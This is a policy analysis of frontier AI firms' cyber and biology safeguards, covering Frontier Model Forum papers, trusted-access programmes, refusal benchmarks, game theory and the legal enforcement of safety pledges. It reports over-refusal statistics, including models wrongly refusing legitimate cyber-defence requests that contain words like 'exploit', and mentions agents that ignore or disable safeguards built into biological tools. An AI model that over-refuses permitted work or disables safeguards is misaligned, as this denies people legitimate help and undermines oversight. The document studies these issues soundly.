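The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) combines cyber thresholds, tests and safeguards in one document. It identifies an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Automation has its own threshold because a human team can attack only a limited number of targets at once, whereas an automated system could attack many continuously.

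The wording of the six firms' cybersecurity thresholds supports this consensus less well than it did in biology. Of those the Forum reproduced, only Microsoft's refer to low-skilled attackers. Amazon's refers to a moderately skilled person, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI do not specify the attacker's skill. Meta also included large-scale fraud and scams. Automation has broader support, as most of the firms mention it in some form. The Forum was interpreting these texts as well as reporting them when it reduced them to two thresholds.

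The firms' tests overlap even less. Developers commonly use capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item, and cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks. They also use question sets, probing by security experts, and trials that compare people working with and without AI. The Frontier Model Forum listed nine public benchmarks that members had cited in their reports, and only two were cited by more than one member. The list was incomplete, but it suggests that firms with similar thresholds tested for them differently. The Forum adds that results are hard to compare because developers give their agents different tools, and that simulated networks often have no defenders.

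The bigger difference from biology is the weight that the Forum gives to honest users. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help an attacker exploit the flaw or the program's owner fix it. The Forum therefore tells firms to consider the benefit to defenders when they set thresholds and choose safeguards. Under some frameworks, firms already assess whether a new ability would help attackers more than defenders, which is a different question from whether attackers could use it at all.

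The report lists several ways to act on this. A developer can train a model to explain security concepts fully while withholding step-by-step help with an attack. It can also use its own models to find flaws in widely used software, or publish defensive tools for others. But the Forum offers no method for the weighing itself. It also left out the consensus marks, so a reader cannot tell which of the listed safeguards all six firms use. The Forum concedes that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires input from policymakers, security experts and other interested groups as well as developers.

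### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

The cyber report has one short entry on trusted access programmes for defenders. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber days before the report came out in February 2026. Anthropic followed with Project Glasswing in April, and the two companies choose their users differently.

OpenAI's programme works roughly like a licence. Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, companies can request access for their security teams, and approved users should get fewer refusals in defensive work. Anthropic chose its participants itself. At launch it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally, to a group of large technology, security and financial companies and a few dozen other organisations that maintain important software.

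A freelance security researcher could apply to OpenAI but had no obvious way into Glasswing. But a small group is easier to supervise, and Anthropic was providing a stronger model than any on general sale. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders but depends more on the quality of its checks. The Frontier Model Forum says checks can fail because applicants fabricate credentials, people change jobs, or a trustworthy organisation employs an untrustworthy person. Small organisations may also lack the staff to get through strict vetting, and so lose access to tools that their larger competitors have.

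Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, which are members of the Forum alongside Anthropic. Including them is easy to justify, because much of the world depends on software they run, and their customers benefit when they fix it. But it also meant that a private company decided to give three of its competitors a model that smaller defenders could not get.

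Trusted access may spread to biology. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum suggested in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that developers consider giving trusted, defensive users the first access to AI agents that use specialised biological software. A year earlier, it had classed identity checks as experimental. Such a scheme could give the flu biologist the answer that the consensus safeguards might deny her, provided that her institute meets the developer's requirements.

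### The unpublished guidance on dual-use requests

The published papers do not cover what a model should answer. The Frontier Model Forum addresses that question in unpublished guidance on dual-use requests, which it prepared through its sharing agreement. In its February 2026 update, the Forum described the material as "emerging practice documents for model outputs" and related test sets for biology and cyber, and it planned to say more about them later in the year.

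As of 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications included neither the documents nor the test sets. Its July brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, is about extending tests beyond English. The Forum's later draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which Tom's Hardware described as an intended standard across vendors, does not address how a model should respond to an ordinary question.

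The effect of the shared test sets depends on whether they specify the right responses. According to the Forum's cyber report, firms usually test safeguards with requests that a model should refuse, answer cautiously or in part, or answer in full, and check the responses against their own policies. If the shared sets contain only requests, each firm can keep judging its model by its own rules, and the sets just make the results easier to compare. If they also specify the right response to each request, every firm that uses them is steering its model towards the same refusals. The Forum has not disclosed which kind it made.

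It makes sense to keep the test sets private, because attackers could imitate the wording of requests that a model should answer, and developers might train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make good scores meaningless. These reasons apply less to the practice documents. Publishing a general principle, such as how much a user's stated profession should count or whether to summarise public research on dangerous viruses, would give attackers little help. It would also let biologists and security researchers tell the Forum whether the principle fits their work, which they cannot do now.

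### When a description becomes a rule

The Forum presents most of these papers as descriptions. The taxonomy states that its list of safeguards is not prescriptive. *Frontier Mitigations* describes what Forum members were using or researching and warns that not every measure suits every model. The consensus marks are consistent with this, because anyone with the six frameworks could check them.

However, other evidence suggests that the Forum helps shape the practices it describes. Its March 2025 brief on reporting consists largely of recommendations about what developers should disclose. At the end of its cyber report, the Forum invited others to help in "refining and harmonizing" how firms implement their frameworks. In its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum claimed a key role in pioneering those frameworks. If that claim is right, the consensus the Forum found in the frameworks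 partly reflected its own earlier advice.

The July 2026 brief on biological tools goes furthest. An AI agent can now choose specialised biological software, run it and interpret the results for someone who could not do so alone. The Frontier Model Forum cited experimental work suggesting that barriers built into each tool will not be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. It concluded that developers may need to combine access restrictions, logs and human review for riskier work. It also advised them to monitor what agents do across many steps, since a single question and answer may reveal nothing. The Forum based this advice on outside research, and the brief has no table of members' existing practices and no consensus marks.

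The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the relevant distinction in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if the basket doesn't match, the detective has to correct his list, whereas the shopper has made a mistake in what he bought.

When the Forum published its consensus marks, they recorded what its member firms were already doing. If Meta had removed refusal training from its framework, the Forum would have had to remove the mark for it. If a new member had lacked automated monitoring, that mark would have had to go too. The marks start to work as rules when people respond to a mismatch by asking the firm to change, which can happen without any edit to the document. A safety team that wants money for better filters can point out that all the competitors have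 them, and a journalist can ask why one company does not. Shared test sets that specify the right responses would work as rules from the beginning, because a mismatch would count as a failure of the model.

Legislation can also help turn shared practice into common rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks that describe, among other things, how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The act does not mention the Forum or require any particular safeguard. But a document in which the Forum, the industry's own association, identifies consensus practices is an obvious place for developers to look for them.

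American negligence law also gives such lists some weight, because courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but custom does not decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners did not supply them. Under this approach, a developer that did not monitor inputs and outputs would struggle to defend that omission after an attack. A developer with both consensus safeguards could still lose if the court decided that all six firms should have been doing more.

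## How alike the firms' restrictions have become

The Forum based its consensus marks on a comparison of six documents, which cannot show how the firms' models treat any one question. Measuring how alike the firms have become therefore requires comparing both the commitments in their frontier frameworks and the requests their models refuse. The members' frameworks have much in common. Their models differ widely on biology and chemistry, but on cybersecurity the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuse many of the same requests.

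### What the frameworks share

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier frameworks in 2023 and has tracked them since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Six are the Forum's members, and the others are Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. METR recorded which of nine elements each framework contains, such as capability thresholds, protection of the model's files against theft, and conditions for halting a release.

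The Forum members' frameworks contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, while the non-members' contain 36. The only element missing among the members is a commitment by Amazon to halt development. The two groups differ most on testing that draws out a model's full abilities, which all six members promise but only one non-member, G42, does.

Some of the gap exists because a company must publish safety guidelines before it can join the Forum. Cohere and NVIDIA also wrote partly about everyday harms such as discrimination, which METR's list fits less well. Counting elements shows only whether a framework covers a subject, not how strictly.

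The table below compares the thresholds. The biological and halting entries come from METR's work, and the members' cyber entries come from the thresholds the Forum reproduced in February 2026.

| Company | Whom the biological threshold concerns | Cyber threshold | Promises to halt if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | | | |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | People with a basic technical background; a higher level for state programmes | Attacker's skill unspecified | Release and development |
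| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training; a higher level for experts making novel threats | Attacker's skill unspecified | Release and development |
| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Attacker's skill unspecified | Release and development |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill; separate outcomes for highly skilled groups | Attacker's skill unspecified; includes large-scale fraud | Release and development |
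| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people at "high", low-skilled people at "critical" | Includes low-skilled attackers | Release and development |
| Amazon | Malicious actors, compared with public research and tools | Moderately skilled attackers | Release only |
| **Outsiders** | | | |
| G42 | People with introductory biology | Any help with cyber threats | Release and development |
| Magic | Non-experts making a pandemic agent; experts making a novel threat | Illustrative levels only | Development only |
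| xAI | Quantitative thresholds for malicious use, including biological weapons | Quantitative thresholds for malicious use, including cyber weapons | Release only |
| Mistral | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework |

Mistral signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, but METR's undated *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the companies that had not published a framework. Mistral may have published one since.

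G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, are outside the Forum but have also used the idea of a non-expert who gets dangerous help from a model. The firms label it differently, though. The "novice" in OpenAI's framework has a basic technical background, much like the person Microsoft calls medium-skilled, and both companies use "high" for a model that helps such a person make a known weapon. Microsoft's "critical" level covers help to people of low skill, whereas OpenAI's covers models that help experts create new threats or that complete the whole process themselves. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to an attacker's resources rather than skill.

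The frameworks are also vague about safeguards. In all twelve, the firms promise some restriction on how people can use a dangerous model, but Amazon promises only "appropriate safeguards" and OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The wording also changes often. The table describes the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4.

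In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The five companies outside the Forum scored lower: xAI got a D, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute did not grade Amazon or Microsoft. The grades are consistent with the gap in METR's entries, but they measure quality rather than similarity, and two firms can earn the same grade for different reasons.

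According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important commitments. Firms can become more alike by loosening their rules together, and a checklist would not show this if each framework kept the same headings.

### Biology: the same requests, 0.1% to 94.6% refused

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models would answer 141 requests for help with protein design in May 2026. The requests came in sets of three that kept the task the same and changed only the target protein. One target was an ordinary human protein, another came from a dangerous organism such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third was a toxin or came from an organism under the tightest controls. The team repeated each request five times, and other AI models classified most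 of the answers. A separate set of 15 requests asked for openly harmful help.

The table gives the share that eight of the models refused.

| Model | Company | Human protein | Dangerous organism | Toxin or tightly controlled organism | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic (member) | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (member) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100.0% |
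| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (member) | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon (member) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (member) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Moonshot AI responded alike to openly harmful requests but differently to requests a working scientist might plausibly make. Across the 141 requests, Llama 3.3's refusal rate was 0.1% and Kimi K2.6's was 94.6%. Forum members' models spanned nearly all of that range.

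Averaging refusal rates across each company's models gives a median of about 4.5% for the five Forum members tested and 4% for the eight non-members. The comparison is crude because it mixes flagship models with small, cheap ones, includes Llama 3.3, which was already old, and omits Microsoft. Still, it gives no sign that belonging to the Forum makes companies refuse at similar rates.

Weidener and colleagues also compared which requests each model refused, since two models can refuse equally often but refuse different things. The models fell into two groups, with OpenAI's two models split between them. Anthropic's four models were grouped with Kimi, Grok and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, while GPT-5.5 was grouped with the models from Google, Amazon and Meta. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write analysis scripts, while most of Anthropic's models were comparatively lenient on that task.

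Anthropic's restrictions had also diverged from those of some other members. Its Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models each refused about a third of the requests about human proteins, while Opus 4.7 refused more than three quarters. All three models refused every request in the most dangerous of the three categories, so the added refusals were all in the less dangerous ones.

### Chemistry: wide gaps inside a single firm

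*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) asked eleven models how to make 282 substances. Fifty were harmless, and the rest were controlled drugs, poisons, explosives, chemical weapons or substances banned in sport. When the models reasoned at length before answering, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused nearly all requests for the controlled substances, Anthropic's Fable 5 refused about 94% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 85%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each refused about 64%. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing.

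Anthropic's models varied almost as widely as the whole industry's, with Opus 5 refusing about a third and Haiku 4.5 almost none. Meta was the most permissive company in the biology test, where its model was Llama 3.3, but the strictest here, where its model was a newer one. That newer model also refused about 95% of the harmless substances. A statement such as "Meta refuses more than Google" therefore means little unless it names the models and the subject.

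The three researchers work for onepot AI, which automates chemistry experiments and would benefit from fewer refusals. This commercial interest could affect which requests they count as harmless, but it doesn't explain why companies treat the same substances so differently. On a list of designer drugs and related compounds, Fable 5 refused every peptide and GPT-5.5 refused none.

Other chemistry tests had similar results. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), some Claude and Llama models refused 60% to 90% of harmful chemistry requests, while many Qwen and DeepSeek models refused fewer than 40%. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), a test of what models know about smells, included a question about whether the nerve agent tabun has an odour. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer, but Anthropic's previous model and the GPT, Gemini,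 Grok, DeepSeek and Llama models all answered.

The firms' models also differ in how they refuse. According to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's models tended to turn down risky chemistry questions in one flat sentence, while Claude models usually gave some explanation. An explanation can help a user decide whether to rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

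### Cybersecurity: a shared line at building an attack

The firms' restrictions have converged most clearly in security work. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and three Chinese models that anyone can download. The models received three separate requests about each of 430 software flaws: to find and explain the flaw, to build a small demonstration that triggers it, and to build a working attack.

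Five of the seven American models refused all 860 requests for a demonstration or an attack. They were Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The refused requests included 157 for demonstrations that security experts had rated as little help to an attacker, because most of the work of turning them into a weapon would remain. The three Chinese models together refused 15 of the 3,870 requests put to them.

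The two companies treated explanations differently. GPT-6 Astra refused five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, while Opus 5.5 refused about half. Opus 5.5 also became less helpful with harmless requests when the user mentioned a reason, such as coursework, while GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed. A programmer would therefore notice a large difference between the companies if she wanted her code checked, but no difference if she wanted proof that a flaw is real.

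Filters or an automatic switch to another model accounted for 99.5% of the American models' refusals. This matters when explaining why the firms' refusals are alike, because a company can change a filter quickly without retraining its model. A warning shared among the firms could therefore, in principle, lead to similar refusals within days. But firms rely on filters to different degrees. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 7,664 test prompts. Anthropic's filter stopped 794 before they reached Opus 5, which refused another 790. OpenAI's systems blocked 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google's blocked 38 and 19 for two Gemini models.

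The CyberDualEval result covers only two members and compares their closed models with downloadable Chinese ones, so it cannot show whether a closed model from a non-member such as xAI would have behaved like OpenAI's. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) covered more companies but used older models. It gave eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and NVIDIA twenty tasks that involved attacking a website. In one version, a bare practice page appeared under the web address of a real organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both OpenAI models refused every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% and NVIDIA's model 3%. In a more realistic version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused nothing and GPT-5.2 refused 62%. The first version alone would have suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI had the same policy.

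Anthropic and OpenAI first organised access for vetted users differently, but their arrangements are becoming more similar. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes refusals by Claude Opus 5 that mention Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and it describes a comparable mechanism at OpenAI. The effect of the restrictions on ordinary work still varies by model. On the same coding tasks, safety systems intervened 43 times with GPT-5.6 Sol, 39 times with Opus 5 and twice with Anthropic's older Opus 4.8.

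Companies that scored cyber requests the same way could still refuse different ones, because they might set different limits. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, proposed judging each request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps defenders, and how often honest users ask for it. They used these properties to build both strict and permissive policies.

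### Reasons for likeness other than the Forum

On this evidence, the firms' restrictions in biology and chemistry have converged little, so there is little convergence to attribute to the Forum. The firms' frameworks are similar, as are OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals of cyber requests, but each of these similarities has several possible causes.

Law and public commitments explain much of the similarity between the firms' written policies. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define risk levels by what a model can do. California's act requires large developers to explain how they set their thresholds. These commitments and rules apply to companies inside and outside the Forum. METR also publishes example frameworks, so some companies may have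 borrowed from the same draft. None of this would make the firms' models refuse the same questions, because California leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

The firms also face the same threats. No company wants its model to help someone make a nerve agent, so companies would refuse such requests even if they had never spoken to each other. This explains why xAI and Moonshot AI treated openly harmful requests the same way the members did.

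Fear of blame also pushes companies toward similar restrictions. A company with weaker filters than its rivals would have to justify the difference after an attack, so each has a reason to match the strictest competitor it can observe. Governments add to the pressure. OpenAI could draw its own conclusions from Anthropic's dispute with the US government over Fable 5 without discussing it through the Forum. These pressures are at least as plausible an explanation for the overlap in cyber refusals as the Forum's influence.

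People also carry methods and habits from one company to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Similar training can also produce similar mistakes. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Models that react to the same words will wrongly refuse the same people, even if their developers have no agreement with each other.

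Shared benchmarks are a weaker explanation for the similarity. Companies that test on the same questions may adjust their filters to the same examples, but the members' reports had few public cyber benchmarks in common.

### What would show the Forum's influence

Two companies would both refuse to help with a nerve agent whether or not they had coordinated, so that similarity is not evidence of coordination. Stronger evidence would be refusing the same harmless request or writing the same arbitrary number into their thresholds. The frameworks contain few coincidences of that kind. OpenAI and Anthropic even chose different baseline years for their biological thresholds, and a jointly drafted rule would probably have used one. The models do refuse some of the same harmless requests, but their reaction to certain words could explain this.

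Overlap between two models' refusals also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. In *FalseReject* (2025), which used general safety prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. Two models that each refused 70% of a set at random would overlap by about 70%. Only overlap beyond what the refusal rates predict suggests a common rule, and that rule might still come from somewhere other than the Forum.

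One way to test the Forum's influence would be to compare members with outsiders. A rough comparison using the published biology results showed almost no difference. A proper comparison would match companies that sell models of similar ability in the same markets, such as OpenAI and xAI. Even then, because the Forum has entry requirements, a difference might reflect the kind of company that joins rather than the effect of joining.

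A stronger test would follow the same companies over time. Researchers would send a fixed set of requests to models from Forum members and from other companies before and after the Forum published a paper. If the paper mattered, the members' refusals on its subject should become more alike while the other companies' did not, and refusals on subjects the Forum does not cover, such as recreational drugs, should not change. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it would remove the effect of anything that changed for every company at once.

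A comparison of members and outsiders over time would be hard to run. Companies adjust filters without announcing it and withdraw old models, so researchers would have to save the models' answers as they went. Outsiders can read the Forum's published papers, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Members may also see drafts and warnings long before publication, so a paper could affect them before its publication date. With only six members, a change in one company's policy could look like a trend.

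None of the studies described here ran either comparison. Weidener and colleagues came closest. They tested whether a company's home region predicted refusals and detected no effect, although they had too few models to rule one out. They also tested for differences between companies and found that the odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for other companies' models, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 78. They followed one company through three versions of a model, but did not relate the changes to anything the Forum had issued. They also did not group companies by Forum membership.

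The Forum's unpublished guidance on dual-use requests is the best place to look for an effect. The companies could test for one themselves, since they have both the guidance and their old models. Outside researchers would need to know when each member received the guidance, and the Forum could release those dates without revealing anything hazardous.

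## What holds firms to the rules, from voluntary pledges to a proposed industry authority

Even if the Forum's guidance changed what a member's models refuse, the member would still need a reason to keep the change once it became expensive, for instance when customers left for a competitor with looser filters. That reason might come from the Forum, rival firms, insurers or the courts. For the six companies, the Forum is probably the weakest of these, and the law, though patchy, is the strongest.

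### What the Forum can do to a member

None of the Frontier Model Forum's three mandates is to police its members. Its published requirements cover what a company must show to join, and no case of the Forum fining, suspending or expelling a member is publicly known. Trade associations often reserve the power to remove members, and the Forum may have done so in its bylaws or in the unpublished sharing agreement.

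Expulsion would be an awkward way to enforce the rules in any case. The expelled company would lose the other firms' warnings about jailbreaks and its say in the guidance, but the remaining five would lose its warnings and fees, and attackers would benefit if its filters then got worse. Because members hold every seat on the operating board, five competitors would have to judge the sixth, which raises competition-law problems.

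The Forum also has few rules that a member could break. Each company may set the Forum's guidance aside, so a company that ignores a biosafety brief has not violated anything. The remaining pressure to comply is embarrassment in front of peers and the public, which did not stop Anthropic from weakening a central promise in its frontier framework in February 2026. Anthropic was still a member in June.

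### Two firms and a costly filter

Economists call the underlying difficulty the free-rider problem. When many parties benefit from something no matter who pays for it, each does better by letting the others pay. An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to safeguards.

Two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep a strict filter against biological misuse. A filter costs its owner 3, mostly because it annoys customers. It also makes a disaster less likely. A disaster involving either firm's model would bring public anger and new laws for both firms, so each filter is worth 2 to each firm. If both firms keep their filters, each gains 4 and pays 3. If only A keeps its filter, A gains 2 and pays 3, while B gains 2 and pays nothing.

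| | B keeps its filter | B drops its filter |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its filter** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A drops its filter** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it drops its filter. B faces the same choice, so both drop their filters and get 0, although both would have preferred 1. These payoffs also exclude the public. If each filter were worth 50 to the public, the firms would still drop them, because neither firm receives any of that 50.

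A penalty can change the result. If an outside body charged 1.5 to any firm without a filter, A would get 0.5 by dropping its filter when B keeps its own, and −1.5 when B does not. Keeping the filter would be better in both cases. Any penalty above 1, the amount a firm gains by dropping its filter, would be enough, but somebody has to notice the missing filter and be able to collect the money.

The problem changes if an attacker refused by one model tries the other. A single filter is then worth nothing, and two filters are worth 4 to each firm. If B keeps its filter, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 0 by dropping it. If B drops its filter, A gets −3 by keeping its own and 0 by dropping it. Each firm now wants to do whatever the other does, so it needs assurance about the other firm more than the threat of a fine. The Forum could provide this without sanctions by letting each company see that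 the others still have their filters in place. It has not said that members use the sharing channel for this.

Assurance among members also does little good if an attacker can use a model outside the arrangement. Some models inside it are already barely guarded, as the protein-design tests showed for Amazon's and Meta's, and so are some Chinese models that anyone can download. These models may be too weak to help much with a weapon, but as they improve, a firm with an expensive filter will find it harder to show that the filter withholds anything a determined attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

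Some safeguards need no outside support. A filter may be worth more than 3 to a company that expects to be blamed for an attack its model assisted, in which case the company will keep the filter whatever its rivals do. Free riding is more tempting with broad filters that annoy many customers and prevent harms that nobody could trace to a particular model.

### Promises that depend on competitors

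Two members address this problem in their frontier frameworks. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also committed not to add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

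Anthropic had promised to halt training or release if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A footnote in the October 2024 version already contained an exception, though people often describe the pledge as unconditional. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

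Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new framework also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If attackers can simply switch models, a lone filter costs its owner 3 and protects nobody, so dropping it does no harm. A careful company that stops alone may also lose customers and influence over policy to a less careful one. OpenAI's clause might even deter a rival from lowering its safeguards, since a rival that expected OpenAI to follow would expect to gain fewer customers.

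But a company that invokes the clause has to decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, although from the outside it can see little more than what the rival's models refuse. It also has to judge, while losing business, whether the extra risk is small. If several firms have such clauses, each can cite another's latest release to justify its own adjustment, and safeguards could decline step by step without any firm intending it. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment would slow this decline, but only if OpenAI kept to it. Deterrence has a similar weakness, because it works only if rivals notice a change quickly, and companies alter their filters without announcing it.

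### What chemical makers and nuclear operators achieved

Other industries have tried to govern themselves after a disaster. Two American cases are especially useful to compare because one had no outside enforcement and the other had a lot.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. They assessed their own progress, and the association set no explicit penalty for those that fell behind.

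Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal records of toxic releases from about 3,600 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. They could then check whether members were improving faster than other firms in the same years.

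King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care had sped up its members' progress, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with dirtier records and better-known names were also more likely to join, so the programme seems to have attracted firms seeking a better reputation. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) used a different method to account for firms choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants.

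Neither study covers Responsible Care's work on transport accidents and relations with neighbours, and the release figures come from the plants themselves. Still, pollution was central to the program's purpose, and neither study found that its code, which carried no penalties, reduced pollution. The association later required outside certification of its members' management systems.

American nuclear utilities did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how it worked. Teams of experienced operators inspected and graded every plant, and INPO gave the grades to the utility's chief executive in confidence. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learned in front of one another who had done well and who badly.

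Each utility had a stake in the others' competence because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The title of Rees's book refers to this shared risk. Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, a common sign of poor operation, fell from about seven a year per plant in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

Peer pressure was not enough on its own. For years, Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO's criticism of its Peach Bottom plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's criticism helped force out the company's top management only after the shutdown, when INPO took it to the directors. The utilities' mutual insurer added financial pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when setting premiums.

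It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility with a nuclear plant belonged, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator was tightening its own rules in the same years. But the threat of a forced shutdown clearly gave INPO's private advice more weight.

As with the nuclear utilities, an accident at one AI company can bring trouble for the others. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation now covers several leading developers, not OpenAI alone. The AI companies differ from the utilities in other ways. Most utilities then had regional monopolies and lost no customers by being candid with each other, whereas the Forum's six members sell to the same customers. No insurer is known to make Forum membership a condition of cover. The government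 showed with Fable 5 that it can stop a model within a day, but it did not act on any grade or guidance from the Forum, so a company that followed all the Forum's advice had no reason to expect gentler treatment.

### How a pledge acquires legal force

The companies that promised frontier frameworks at the Seoul summit also agreed to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. No government could fine a company for breaking the promise. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, which was the easiest part of the pledge.

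Formal standards are one way to strengthen such promises. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares five Forum members' frameworks with international risk-management standards, describes a standard as a document that parties develop by consensus and that a recognised body approves and reviews every few years. The Forum's briefs do not go through this approval. INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards, has a draft standard in this area, INCITS 594. A finished standard would still be voluntary, but contracts, insurers and courts could refer to it much more easily than to a company's own policy.

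European law already backs similar practices with penalties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them an accepted way to show that they comply. The frameworks described in its safety chapter have much the same contents as the firms' own, including risk levels, safeguards and a process for deciding on release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused but is still subject to the act. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

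California's transparency act for frontier AI, often called SB 53, takes a lighter approach. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company's own commitments therefore become legally binding, including whatever it says about "industry-consensus best practices". But the company may amend its framework, even to loosen its safeguards, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

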